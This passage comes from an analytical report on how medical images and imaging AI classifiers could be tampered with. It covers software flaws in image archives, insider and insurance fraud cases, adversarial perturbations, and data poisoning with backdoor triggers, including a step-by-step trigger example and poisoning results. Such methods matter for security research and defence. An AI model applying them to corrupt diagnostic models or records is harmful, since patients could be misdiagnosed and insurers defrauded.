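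A decoy study gives some evidence of what outsiders do when they find an archive that would let them store images. In *DICOMHawk*, Elzer, Mongardini and colleagues (2026) ran a realistic decoy archive in up to three locations over 424 days, with a logging failure in late 2025. It accepted the store command and held real anonymised scans under invented names. Outsiders opened 9,889 sessions but did nothing further in most of them. They sent one request to retrieve a scan and 26 searches, 15 of them from one university address, probably for a research survey. Nobody tried to store an image. However, the decoys were on a university network and in commercial data centres, so they would not have attracted someone targeting a particular patient at a particular hospital.

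### Flaws in archive software

An attacker may also exploit a flaw in the archive's software, from the internet or from elsewhere in the hospital. Even an archive with no direct internet connection is usually on the hospital's internal network so that doctors can view scans. Mirsky and colleagues describe how an intruder could reach the archive through an office PC, a doctor's laptop or a partner clinic. They also mention that a researcher at the security company McAfee had shown how to view and modify a patient's 3D images through archives' web portals.

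Official advisories describe several kinds of flaw that could let someone change an image. The most direct is a failure to check who is connecting. SecurityWeek's *Orthanc Server Vulnerability Poses Risk to Medical Data, Healthcare Operations* reports a 2025 CISA advisory about a critical authentication flaw in old versions of Orthanc, a free image server used worldwide. Other flaws let an attacker run programs on the server and so alter whatever it stores. BeyondMachines' *Critical Orthanc DICOM Server Vulnerabilities Expose Healthcare Systems to RCE and DoS* lists nine more flaws in Orthanc, some of which could let an attacker take over the server by sending it a malicious file.

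A third kind of flaw lets an attacker write files where they shouldn't be able to. Brüggemann's group found 397 exposed systems with an old version of DCMTK, a free toolkit that many imaging products contain. Known flaws in that version let an attacker write DICOM files and run programs. Agarwal (2026), in *OFFIS DCMTK*, announced five newer flaws on June 30, 2026, just after CISA published them. By then, the developers had corrected the source code but had not released a corrected version. At least one of the five exposes patient information rather than threatening the images themselves, according to Paubox's *dicom toolkit flaws raise security concerns for medical imaging software*.

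DCMTK accounted for 1,477 of the 3,979 open services that Yaben's group found, more than any other product. A hospital may not know that it depends on the toolkit, because it comes inside other companies' software. Updates reach these systems slowly. Over three scans, Yaben's group saw signs of updated software on only 87 of the services that remained reachable, and the warnings they sent after the April scan had produced little change by May.

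### Discs and scans from other hospitals

Patients often bring earlier scans on a disc, and hospitals send scans to each other over networks. Once staff import such a scan, it is stored in the receiving hospital's shared archive. The hospital has no original to compare it with, and staff commonly relabel it with the local patient number, which can hide a mismatch in the original details.

Tampering with a scan on a disc requires little access, because the patient or a relative may have the disc at home for days. This affects only one patient, but an attacker who controls a linked clinic's system could alter everything that clinic sends. The clinic may also be easier to break into than the hospital. Mirsky and colleagues note that private clinics often have much simpler networks, sometimes connected directly to the internet.

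They mention that an attacker could swap a disc, but think an attack over the network is more likely. They assume the attacker is an outsider who wants to harm a hospital patient. Their reasoning applies less well to someone who alters their own scan to support an insurance claim, since that person already has the disc. The forgery studies suggest an altered scan would pass a radiologist's inspection, but those researchers did not test whether a hospital's import procedure would catch it.

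The gateway's rules determine whether the classifier reads an imported scan. Many hospitals would have no reason to run a nodule classifier on a scan that another hospital has already reported. An altered imported scan can still do harm as the earlier image in a comparison, for example by making an old nodule look new.

A disc can also carry a file designed to attack the computer that opens it. CISA's *MicroDicom DICOM Viewer*, an advisory from June 2025, describes a flaw in a viewing program that attackers could exploit if a user opened a malicious image file or visited a malicious website. CISA rated the possible damage to data integrity as high. A month earlier, it had reported a similar flaw in the same program that required the user to open a malicious file.

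### Viewing workstations

Radiologists read scans on workstations in the department, on their own computers at home and sometimes on mobile devices. An attacker who controls one of these can alter a scan as the viewing software loads it, without touching the archive. CT-GAN takes milliseconds to alter a scan, so the radiologist would not notice a delay.

Tampering with images in a radiologist's viewer affects only the scans that person opens, and the classifier still receives the true scan. If the attacker removed a nodule from the radiologist's screen, the classifier could still flag it, but the radiologist would see a mark on apparently healthy lung and might dismiss it as a false alarm. A colleague who opened the same scan on another computer would see the nodule. The risk is greater if the viewer can save images back to the archive, because the false version could then replace the shared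 copy.

Viewers have had many published flaws. CISA's *Cybersecurity Alerts & Advisories* page lists seven advisories on medical imaging software between March 20 and July 17, 2025, most of them about viewers. A flaw that lets an attacker run a program on the workstation could lead to an altered image, as could weak protection of software updates. CISA's *MicroDicom DICOM Viewer* (2025) describes a version that did not properly check the identity of its update server, so an attacker who could already intercept the traffic to that server could alter that traffic.

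Other flaws only stop the software from working. Blue Goat Cyber's *Medixant RadiAnt DICOM* describes an advisory on another viewer that a malicious file could crash. A crash would delay a diagnosis without falsifying it, so counting advisories overstates the number of ways to tamper with a scan.

### The gateway that feeds the classifier

The gateway and the preparation software are the last places where a scan can be altered before the classifier reads it. An attacker who controls them can alter the classifier's copy of a scan without changing the archived one, or change the routing rule so that certain scans never reach the classifier.

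An attacker here can also learn which scans the classifier receives from the gateway's settings, and exactly how they are resized and trimmed from the preparation software. This information is harder to get upstream. If the model's parameters are on the same server, the attacker can calculate a white-box perturbation, but someone with that much control could also change the classifier's answer directly.

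There is less direct evidence for gateways than for archives or scanner links. The internet scans may have counted some gateways among their DICOM services, but the results don't distinguish them. The main concern is that gateways and preparation programs use the same free software libraries as other imaging products. In June 2026, CISA published an advisory on pynetdicom, a library for sending and receiving DICOM files, according to WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) CISA ICS Advisories, Additional Alerts, Updates, and Bulletins* (2026). Cyber Centre's *[Control systems] CISA ICS security advisories (AV26-297)* (2026) lists a CISA advisory from three months earlier on GDCM, a library for reading those files.

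Paubox reports that GDCM is built into SimpleITK and the Insight Toolkit, which developers often use to prepare scans for models, and that many organisations may not realise they have it. The warnings about GDCM concerned crashes, which would leave the classifier without an image instead of giving it a false one.

An attacker who controls a gateway can sometimes tamper with the shared copy too. Many classifiers return their marks as new files in the archive, so the gateway may have permission to store files there. The attacker could use that permission to add false images to a patient's record, and to replace existing ones if the archive allowed it. When the preparation software runs in a vendor's data centre, a single break-in could alter the model's copies for every hospital that uses the service without changing the hospitals' own archives.

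## Insiders and people entitled to submit images

An insider is a person whose job gives them authorised access to the relevant systems or data, such as the radiographer who sends scans to the archive. An entitled submitter is a person or organisation that is allowed to send images to a classifier it doesn't control, such as a clinic that sends skin photographs to an insurer. The clinic controls each photograph until handing it over.

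A dermatologist can be both an insider in the clinic's records system and a person entitled to submit images to the insurer. With insider access, the dermatologist could alter the photograph in the patient's record, so colleagues would see the false version too. The dermatologist could also leave the record unchanged and send the insurer a different image.

Insiders and people entitled to submit images can tamper with them without breaking in. A radiographer logs in as part of the job, and a clinic sends photographs to an insurer because the insurer asks for them. An outsider would first need a hidden device, a stolen password or a software flaw to reach a scan.

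Access controls check who is making a request and whether they have permission. They can stop a receptionist from deleting a scan, but they can't detect a false report by a radiologist who has permission to write reports, and the log will show only that an authorised user filed a report. Encryption has the same limit, because it protects a file from people between the sender and the recipient, not from a dishonest sender. A hospital can require a second person to approve certain changes, but an insurer can't easily arrange that inside every clinic that sends it images.

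Unlike a remote attacker, an insider risks being identified, because the log contains the insider's name and anyone who later doubts the scan knows whom to ask.

### Motives and simplest means

The table gives plausible motives for eight actors and the simplest way each could get what they want. Hardly any of these methods involve editing pixels.

| Actor | Position | Possible motive | Simplest means |
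|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographer | Insider | Hiding a mistake, or a share in a billing fraud | Scan one person under another's name, or copy an old image into a new record |
| Radiologist | Insider | Payment for needless procedures, or hiding a missed cancer | Write a false report on a genuine scan |
| Archive administrator | Insider | A bribe, blackmail or a grudge | Refile, delete or replace a stored scan |
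| Supplier's engineer | Insider | A bribe, a grudge, or hiding a product's faults | Change a setting, such as the classifier's cut-off |
| Billing clinician | Both | Higher payments | Enter a code that pays more, or send another patient's image |
| Trial sponsor | Entitled submitter | A favourable result for a drug | Choose which patients, scans or measurements count |
| Insurer | Usually the classifier's owner | Paying for fewer procedures | Refuse the claim, or raise the cut-off |
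| Patient | Entitled submitter | Compensation, benefits, or hiding a disease | Send somebody else's scan |

A supplier's engineer may maintain equipment at many hospitals, so one dishonest engineer could affect more scans than anyone on a single hospital's staff. An engineer who retrains the classifier could also corrupt its training set.

An insurer that runs the classifier has no need to doctor images, because it can raise the cut-off and turn down borderline patients. It becomes an entitled submitter only where it has to rely on a classifier that someone else controls.

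A patient may want evidence of an injury for a compensation claim, or may want to hide a disease from a life insurer. In The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, Tordjman warns that a fabricated fracture could support fraudulent litigation. A patient who photographs a mole at home also controls the camera. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that researchers made three skin cancer apps misjudge melanomas by attaching barely visible stickers to phone cameras, with success rates of 50% to 80%.

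### Changing the record instead of the image

Money and treatment usually depend on what someone writes about a scan. Finlayson and colleagues explain that payment for a US patient often depends on diagnosis and treatment codes. Some doctors and hospitals "upcode", choosing the codes that pay most, and insurers spend millions of dollars looking for unjustified codes. An insurer may ask for a test result as proof, but until it does, a false code needs no supporting image.

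A false report can be enough to defraud an insurer even when the insurer holds the image. Justia's *United States v. Paulus* (2018) summarises a case in which prosecutors accused a cardiologist of overstating blockages on angiograms (X-ray images of the heart's arteries) so that he could bill for stents, the small tubes that hold an artery open. The appeal court held that the degree of blockage is a fact that can be proved, so a doctor who deliberately inflates it is lying, and commits fraud if the purpose is to bill for a more expensive procedure. The same court vacated the cardiologist's convictions in 2020, so the ruling is useful here for that principle, not as proof of his guilt.

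The case also shows the weakness of lying only in the report, because nobody had altered the angiograms and other people could check them. According to Justia, an anti-fraud contractor audited 19 of them and concluded that in seven the blockage was too small to warrant a stent. A forged angiogram would have supported the false report, so altering the image is most useful to a fraudster who expects someone to check it.

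Others have lied about who read a scan. Part B Insider's *Couple Gets Prison Time for Masquerading as Physicians in Portable X-ray Scam* describes a New Jersey couple who owned two imaging companies. Between 2006 and 2014 they posed as the physicians who interpreted the X-rays, falsified documents, and collected over $4.8 million from Medicare (the US public insurance programme mainly for older people) and other insurers.

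The record may also describe care that never took place. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Medical employee sentenced to prison for insurance fraud, impersonating doctor*, an office manager at an Arizona clinic invented visits in which he received physical therapy after a car accident, to support his own injury claim, which paid at least $45,000. Language models have made such documents easier to produce. Recamara (2026) points out in *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* that one prompt can now generate the paperwork for a procedure nobody performed, even if the user doesn't know the clinical terms or billing codes.

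Sometimes the image and the record are both genuine, but taking the image is itself the fraud. Smith reports in *Investigators see through California doctor's X-ray scam* that a court convicted an orthopaedic surgeon on ten felony counts for giving patients medically unnecessary X-rays.

Deliberately matching a scan to the wrong patient can also cause a misdiagnosis when a classifier reads the scan. If a radiographer files a diseased scan under a healthy person's name, the classifier reports the disease correctly, but the hospital attaches the result to the healthy person.

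### Finlayson's three fraud scenarios

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues proposed the best-known scenarios for this kind of fraud to show why someone would perturb a medical image.

In the first case, a dermatologist perturbs skin photographs to satisfy an insurer's classifier. He is based on a real Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. US dermatologists generally earn a fee for each procedure, so they can make money from unnecessary ones. The real doctor did not have to fool a classifier. The scenario is about what someone like him would do if insurers introduced one to catch him.

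The second scenario concerns drug trials. Researchers often judge a cancer drug by tumour burden, the amount of tumour visible on scans. Finlayson and colleagues suppose the FDA starts requiring a deep learning system to measure it. A company could then perturb the scans so that its drug appears to work, and could even publish them afterwards, because nobody would see the change. The motive is strong. In one study they cite, the median revenue from a cancer drug was $1.67 billion four years after approval.

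But this attack is probably riskier in a trial than in a single claim. A single wrong answer may pass for an ordinary error, but in a trial the system would have to be wrong on many scans, and nearly always in the drug's favour. If radiologists measured the released scans by hand, that pattern could expose the company even though each image looked untouched.

In the third scenario, the insurer is the attacker. Suppose a government rule requires insurers to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirms diabetic eye disease. An insurer can't change the rule, but it could perturb the mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualify. The attack makes sense only if someone else controls the classifier or inspects its settings.

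The group's 2019 article in *Science* put more weight on incentives. Ridley (2019), in *Are AI algorithms vulnerable to manipulation by users?*, summarises it as saying that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack on healthcare AI, but that cruder manipulation was extremely common in billing, including upcoding and small changes to billing codes to avoid a refusal. In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Finlayson described such practices as early forms of adversarial attack. He expected trouble wherever the person sending in data has a different goal from the owner of the system that analyses it, which fairly describes the position of people entitled to submit images. He was not worried about murderous doctors, because he thought there were far more effective ways to kill a person.

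In the same Axios article, Matthew Lungren, a Stanford specialist in medical imaging AI, raised a similar objection to the fraud scenarios: "There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system, frankly." The false codes, readings and visits described above support his point.

In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) instead argues that the *Science* article treats doctors as the likely attackers and neglects insurers. The insurer scenario from 2018 partly addresses this, although Slee was criticising the later *Science* article.

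Slee's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that an observer can't tell a workaround from an adversarial example when the true diagnosis is uncertain. A workaround is an input crafted to make a system correct its mistake, whereas an adversarial example is crafted to cause one. Doctors have long bent payment rules for their patients, as an American Medical Association survey found about twenty years before Slee wrote. Slee worries that storing a hash of each image at capture, which Finlayson's group recommends, would stop honest workarounds along with fraud.

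This objection is stronger for codes and for the choice of image than for edited pixels. Suppose a dermatologist photographs a mole five times and sends the one picture that the classifier calls cancerous. All five files are genuine, and the dermatologist may be correcting an error caused by the lighting or may be seeking a false answer. A doctor who honestly disagrees can take another photograph or appeal, and so has much less reason to edit the pixels.

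### Which assumptions have come true

All three scenarios assume that software will do work that people did in 2018, and some software now does. In April 2018, the FDA permitted the first device that diagnoses from images without a clinician's input, for diabetic eye disease. AEYE Health's camera system and Vara's breast-screening software have since extended the practice within narrow limits.

Insurers also use algorithms to look for fraud, and were already hiring technology firms to do this in 2019, often with AI tools, according to Axios. Highmark, a US health insurer, is now adding a tool that looks for pixel-level anomalies in medical images, according to RecentlyHeard's *AI-powered Healthcare Fraud Has Insurers On Their Toes*. If Highmark relies on it, a dishonest clinic will have to fool a model that checks whether an image is authentic, rather than whether the patient is ill. Such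 detection may be difficult. The Straits Times reports that in Tordjman's study, four general-purpose AI models identified fake X-rays with 57% to 85% accuracy.

The dermatology scenario also requires an insurer that pays or refuses claims according to a classifier's diagnosis. Finlayson and colleagues thought this "seemingly inevitable", but neither the clinical use of autonomous software nor the use of software to screen claims for fraud establishes it. The trial scenario requires a regulator that accepts an algorithm's measurement as the trial's result. In 2018 the FDA was increasingly approving drugs on the basis of imaging, but that is a smaller step, because people can still make the measurements.

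### Documented cases of false images

Prosecutors and health authorities have dealt with false medical images in several insurance cases, and the methods were simpler than anything in the scenarios.

Thomas O'Lear ran an Ohio company that took X-rays of nursing-home residents. *President of Radiology Services Company Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* (2022), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio, reports that he billed public insurance programmes for thousands of X-rays and related services that the company never provided, including about 151 for patients who had already died. He also took several X-rays in one visit and billed for them as if each came from a different day, to charge for transporting the machine each time.

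O'Lear needed false images once an insurer audited him. He forged order forms and radiology reports, and he reused one X-ray as different images of the same patient and even as images of different patients. This is substitution, aimed at the auditors rather than a classifier. It requires no image-editing skill, but a search for duplicate images would probably catch it. He received about $2 million and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

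The dentist Scott Charmoli persuaded patients that they needed crowns, broke their teeth with his drill before imaging them, then sent insurers the photographs and X-rays of the damage, according to *Federal Jury Finds Grafton Dentist Guilty of Healthcare Fraud and False Statements* (2022), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Wisconsin. The insurers assumed that the images showed the teeth before treatment. Busch, in *Dentist convicted of breaking teeth sentenced to prison*, reports a sentence of 54 months and the forfeiture of more than $1 million.

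Charmoli's targets were again the insurers' reviewers, but his images would have passed almost any technical check as well. They were unedited, uncopied images of real damage in the right patient's mouth, so a hash stored at capture would have matched. A classifier that reported a broken tooth would have been correct, because he lied about when the tooth broke and who broke it. The number of procedures was more revealing, with data from a single insurer placing him in or above the 95th percentile of Wisconsin dentists for crowns in each year from 2016 to 2019.

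The clearest insider case comes from Wuxi, in eastern China. *Wuxi hospital fined and shut down due to illegal use of funds* (Zou, 2024) reports that the authorities fined Hongqiao Hospital 58.95 million yuan (about $8.24 million) and revoked its licence for fabricating medical records and services to obtain money from the medical insurance fund. According to China Daily, a physician would invent a hospital stay to suit a patient's state of health, and an ultrasound technician would copy matching images from the hospital's database of real patients. Each false record brought in 5,000 to 8,000 yuan, which the participants shared.

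The technician needed no access beyond what the job already gave. The mistakes were typical of work done in bulk. The Nanjinger's *Wuxi Hospital Shut Down and 15 Investigated as Criminals in Insurance Fraud* mentions nearly identical CT images under several patients' names and a machine that supposedly did two MRI scans in a minute. China Daily reports that a radiologist at the hospital found written scan diagnoses without the images or bar codes that should have accompanied them. The fraud targeted the insurance fund and apparently its human reviewers, not a diagnostic model.

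A court can also be the target of a false image, and experts may struggle to identify one. AAFS (2006), from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, describes the trial of a dentist who claimed, shortly before it began, to have found a copy of a child's missing X-ray. Another dentist testified that the copy didn't match X-rays he himself had taken of the child. A dental school lecturer testifying for the defence thought the copy and those X-rays showed the same child, and under cross-examination said he was 90% certain.

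AI-altered pictures have begun to appear in insurance prosecutions, though the examples from 2026 are not medical and involved no diagnostic classifier. The North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Guilford County woman faces insurance fraud, related charges for using AI* (2026) reports charges against a woman accused of altering photographs to claim for damaged belongings. Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas Park woman arrested for using AI to make fake insurance claim* describes a similar allegation about a motorcycle. In that case, police had recorded an earlier date for the crash, so the insurer could dispute the claim without analysing the pictures.

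Such fraud may still be uncommon in healthcare. UPMC, a large health organisation in Pennsylvania, told reporters that it had not seen a significant number of AI-generated attempts, and RecentlyHeard reports the same of the state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. But organisations can count only the attempts they notice, and prosecutions also cover only fraud that someone detected. O'Lear reused one X-ray so often that it stood out, whereas a clinic that submitted one careful forgery might never be prosecuted.

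### Insiders in the breach statistics

Discussions of insider risk often quote statistics on data breaches. Verizon's latest annual compilation, the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, attributes 19% of 1,438 confirmed healthcare breaches (about 273) to people inside the organisation and 81% to outsiders.

Very few of those are likely to involve altered scans, because Verizon defines a breach as an incident in which data demonstrably reached someone unauthorised. A radiographer who changed a scan without showing it to an outsider would not have caused a breach. The change could still count as an "incident", Verizon's broader term, which also covers harm to the integrity or availability of data. But only 54 of the 1,492 healthcare incidents were not also breaches, and those 54 could include attacks that only took a system offline.

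Many internal breaches are accidents. The most common error is misdelivery, or sending data to the wrong recipient, at around 40% (The HIPAA Journal, *Verizon*, 2026). Lost devices and documents account for around 25%, and wrongly configured systems for around 20%. Deliberate abuse of access, which Verizon calls privilege misuse, includes staff snooping on records or stealing them and accounts for only 3% of breaches across all industries.

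Older figures were much higher. Verizon's 2018 report on health information found that 58% of 1,368 incidents involved insiders (Dissent, 2018, *Verizon 2018 Protected Health Information Data Breach Report*), and a figure of 56% quoted in 2019 dates from the same period. Fortune (2018) lists the motives in the 2018 report as financial gain, such as tax fraud with stolen identities (48%), curiosity about celebrities or relatives (31%), and convenience (10%), which have little to do with changing diagnoses.

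The insiders' share could have fallen from 58% to 19% without hospital staff becoming more honest or careful, because the older figure covers incidents and the newer one covers only breaches. A rise in ransomware attacks from outside would also shrink the share, even if insiders caused as many breaches as before.

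## Corrupted training data, compromised models and accidental pipeline faults

Someone can make a classifier misread genuine scans by corrupting the images or labels it learns from, which is called data poisoning. Poisoning may degrade the model generally, so that it makes more mistakes with all kinds of patients. It may instead create a backdoor, a learned fault that stays hidden until an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an X-ray.

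An attacker who poisons training data to degrade a model's general performance has nothing more to do after training, because the errors appear on ordinary scans. A backdoor has no effect unless the trigger reaches the model in use, so the attacker usually needs access to the training data and later to the scans the model reads. Chang and colleagues treat control over the images at deployment as a requirement for a backdoor attack. A clinic that submits photographs to an insurer already has that control and could add the trigger to the photographs for any claim it wanted approved. A criminal who had poisoned a hospital's training data would still have to get into the scanner, the archive or the gateway.

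### How a model learns a trigger

Suppose an attacker wants a chest X-ray classifier to miss pneumonia on demand.

1. The attacker adds a white square to some X-rays that show pneumonia, labels them "normal" and gets them into the training set.
2. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss over the whole set. On the poisoned X-rays, the signs of pneumonia point to the wrong label. The easiest way to reduce the loss there is to rely on the square, which they all share and no other X-ray has.
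3. The other X-rays still teach the model to recognise pneumonia. They contain no squares, so they don't contradict the false lesson.
4. In use, the model reads ordinary X-rays as well as before. When an X-ray contains the square, the model calls it normal, whatever the lungs look like.

Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, write this kind of training as a single sum, which in simplified notation is

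$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} L(f_\theta(x), y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} L(f_\theta(B(x)), t)$$

Here $D_c$ is the set of clean images and $D_p$ is the much smaller set of poisoned ones. The function $B$ adds the trigger to an image, and $t$ is the label the attacker wants. The developer believes that training minimises only the first sum. Training can make both sums small at once, so the model's accuracy on clean images need not fall.

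In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) ran almost exactly this attack on PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of chest X-rays with 4,708 training images. The trigger was a white 3-by-3-pixel square, and the target label was "normal". The table gives averages over five training runs. Attack success is the share of pneumonia X-rays with the square that the model classified as normal.

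| Training images poisoned | Attack success | Accuracy on untouched X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 86.6% |
| 1% (about 47) | 98.9% | 86.9% |
| 5% (about 235) | 99.9% | 86.2% |
| 10% (about 471) | 100% | 75.6% |

The square alone does almost nothing to a clean model (first row). At 1% and 5%, a developer who tested the model on untouched X-rays would see no sign of the attack. At 10%, accuracy fell on average but varied a lot between runs.

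The experiment was an easy case for the attacker, though. The images are only 28 by 28 pixels, so the square covers about 1% of the picture, and it is at maximum brightness. A radiologist would see it on a full-size X-ray, but no one would view the image in the unattended setting.

A reviewer who compared the poisoned X-rays with their labels might also notice that the labels were wrong. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls this type of attack dirty-label poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the image but leaves its correct label, so a reviewer would see no mismatch. This suits someone who can write to an archive but can't influence the labelling.

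Poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy is harder to hide than a backdoor, because it shows up in ordinary accuracy tests. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares backdoors with label flipping, giving training images wrong labels without adding a trigger. The images were handwritten digits and items of clothing, not scans. Backdoors succeeded at least 96.7% of the time, and on the digits they changed accuracy on trigger-free images by no more than 1.15 percentage points. Label flipping did not preserve accuracy in this way.

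### The claim that 100 to 500 samples are enough

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) offers a framework for thinking about data poisoning in medicine. Its evidence comes from 41 security studies dated 2019 to 2025, and it adds eight hypothetical attack scenarios. In one, a person with access to the PACS poisons a pneumonia classifier. In another, the attacker targets a supplier whose model many hospitals use.

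The framework rates its confidence as "medium" for five scenarios and "low" for the other three. None is rated "high", which would require direct support from experiments relevant to health care. The estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice an attack is also expert judgement rather than a measurement from real cases.

Abtahi and colleagues claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical model however large the training set is, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. They cite five studies for this. According to their reference list, three are about language models, and the other two, *BadNets* by Gu and colleagues and a 2018 study of "trojaning" by Liu and colleagues, concern neural networks in general. The idea that the size of the training set doesn't matter comes mainly from one of the language-model studies, a 2025 study by Souly and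 colleagues that found a "near-constant" number of poison samples to be enough.

For medical images, the framework gives a range of 100 to 500 samples and a success rate of 70% to 95%. The only study it cites there is *BadNets*, whose experiments used handwritten digits and traffic signs. The support may be broader, since the same entry mentions "some medical imaging datasets" without naming them, and the table refers readers to ten more studies in an online supplement. But none of the five main studies appears to be an experiment on medical images.

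It is well established that someone can put a backdoor in a medical image classifier. Chang and colleagues list earlier attacks on models for chest X-rays and COVID-19, and Tamang cites one that worked on skin lesions, kidney tumours and endoscopy images. It is less certain that a fixed number of poisoned images is enough whatever the size of the dataset. Tamang needed only about 47, fewer than the framework's minimum, but used one medical dataset at one size, so we can't tell whether 47 would still be enough among a million.

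### When the number matters more than the share

In the framework's opening example, an insider slips about 250 poisoned images into a training set of one million, and the model then starts missing early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. Those images make up 0.025% of the set, or one in 4,000. In a set of 10,000 images, the same 250 would be 2.5%.

There is a reason why the larger set may give little protection. Suppose the developer trains in batches of $b$ images, with a step size $\eta$, and passes through the whole set $E$ times. In each pass, every image moves the parameters once, by an amount proportional to $\eta / b$. If only the $m$ poisoned images contain the trigger, they do nearly all the work of setting the model's response to it. The total push towards the wrong label is then roughly

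$$E \cdot m \cdot \frac{\eta}{b} \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the average strength of the push from one poisoned image. The size of the training set does not appear. With three to five passes, 250 images give the model 750 to 1,250 exposures to the trigger, as Abtahi and colleagues point out. The clean images get repeated just as often, but since they don't contain the trigger, the repetition does little to undo what the model has learned about it.

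This sketch leaves out two common practices that make the share of corrupted examples matter again. Developers often make fewer passes through a larger set, which reduces $E$. Many also use weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step, so with a larger set, what the model learned from the corrupted examples has more time to fade.

The share also matters when clean images contain the trigger, which is a serious problem for the framework's opening example. Its attacker can contribute training data but can't alter the scans the finished model reads, so the trigger has to be an existing patient trait, such as age or sex. Suppose the million scans include 10,000 correctly labelled cancers in women over 70, and the attacker adds 250 more with the label "healthy". Only about 2.4% of the cancers in that group would then have a false label, so the model would mostly learn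 to label them correctly. The success rates in the cited experiments come from inputs with a trigger, and an artificial mark that no clean image contains is much easier to learn than a demographic group.

How much corrupted training data degrades a classifier's overall performance depends mostly on the share of examples affected. Radiologists already disagree about many images, so 250 random wrong labels in a million would make no noticeable difference.

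Work on medical language models supports the distinction. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), Yang, Jin and colleagues trained models on patient notes paired with harmful answers, such as recommendations for unnecessary scans. They wanted the models to give such answers to patient notes in general, without a special trigger. The attack needed a substantial number of poisoned examples and grew stronger as their share rose. For needless CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned.

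### Labels, public datasets and joint training

Changing a label requires no image editing. A dishonest annotator could do it, and so could anyone with access to the file where a labelling project stores its results. False labels can also be a by-product of fraud. If a radiologist reports disease that isn't there in order to bill for treatment, software that extracts labels from old reports will copy the false diagnosis into the training set.

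An attacker can affect more models by tampering with a public dataset, because many developers train on the same few collections. The attacker could poison a collection before its release or offer an altered copy on another website. A developer can detect an altered copy by comparing it with the original, but that comparison doesn't help if the original is corrupt.

In federated learning, hospitals share model updates but not scans, so nobody outside a hospital can check its images for poisoning. Abtahi and colleagues describe a group of 50 hospitals with about 20,000 images each, one of which adds 250 poisoned images. The poisoned images make up roughly one in 80 of that hospital's images, and an internal audit might find them, but they are only one in 4,000 across the group.

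A malicious participant can alter the update it sends to the central server without poisoning any images. If 50 hospitals count equally, the server gives each update a weight of 2% when it combines them. The attacker can exaggerate its update to compensate, although an unusually large one would stand out. The server can use averaging rules that ignore outliers, but Abtahi and colleagues cite attacks that evade such rules by staying within the normal range.

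Each participant also receives the shared model, so a dishonest one can use white-box access to calculate perturbations. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) simulated joint training among five participants on small images of colon tissue, kidney cells and organs on CT. They assumed that an attacker at one participant had full access to the model. Perturbations severely reduced accuracy, especially when they were calculated in many steps. These results concern perturbations, so they don't show how easily one hospital could plant a backdoor.

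### Pretrained weights and software libraries

Many developers start from downloaded pretrained weights, the parameters a model has already learned. If those weights contain a backdoor, the new model can inherit it even if every image in the developer's training set is genuine.

Khan and colleagues studied a particularly small component of this kind, the learned prompt. Some newer medical models compare an image with a written description of each disease. A hospital can adapt such a model by prompt learning, which trains only a short sequence of numbers placed before each disease name and leaves the main model unchanged. The learned prompt is easy to share, so an attacker could post a backdoored one in a public repository or sell the adaptation as a service. According to Khan and colleagues, earlier work with this method achieved more than 90% attack success on several medical models while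 preserving accuracy on clean images.

Khan and colleagues used four models and six datasets of chest X-rays and tissue slides to test whether a backdoored prompt still works when a hospital uses it with a different model. The backdoors did transfer, but success depended on the dataset, and transfer from one model to another didn't always mean transfer in the opposite direction. The attacker also has to add the trigger to the patient's image later. Khan and colleagues describe the trigger as imperceptible noise, although the published algorithm also adds a patch.

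A compromised software library could remove this need for a second point of access, because the same preparation library often runs in both training and use, and a malicious version could insert the trigger at both stages. The flaws that CISA has announced in imaging libraries are programming mistakes, not deliberate sabotage, though some could help an attacker gain access.

Abtahi and colleagues cite SolarWinds as a precedent for an attack through a supplier. Attackers compromised the software company's build process, and thousands of organisations received the malicious version. In the medical equivalent, an attacker adds 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples while a supplier trains a general imaging model, and 50 to 200 institutions inherit the backdoor. SolarWinds shows that malicious code can spread through trusted updates, but it isn't evidence that a backdoor in a model's weights would survive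 when each hospital retrains the model on its own scans. Abtahi and colleagues cite research on persistent backdoors to support that claim. They present the whole scenario as a projection, not a documented incident.

### From the archive into the next version

An attacker who can alter archived images can also affect future versions of a classifier that is retrained on them. Suppose someone adds a fake nodule to a stored CT scan to frighten one patient, and the radiologist reports a nodule. Two years later, the scan becomes training data, labeled "nodule" on the basis of that report. A manufacturer may then ship the retrained model to all its customers.

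In this case, the harm to the model would probably be slight. The forged image shows a nodule and is labelled "nodule", so the image and label match. At worst, the model learns a little about how forged nodules look. Removing a nodule has a similar result if the label comes from the deceived radiologist's report.

A tampered scan becomes misleading training data when its label comes from a source other than the image. If an attacker removed a cancer from a scan and a biopsy later confirmed the cancer, the training set would contain healthy-looking lung labelled "cancer". One such scan among thousands would still have little effect, and it would look like an ordinary labelling mistake.

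Deliberate poisoning through the archive would take much more work, because the attacker doesn't choose which scans the developer will use. If the developer takes a random tenth of the archive, getting 250 poisoned scans into the training set means altering about 2,500, any of which a clinician might open. A faint trigger would also have to survive the preparation software. An employee who selects or exports the training scans could achieve the same result by altering 250 files, without changing the archive.

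### Accidental faults

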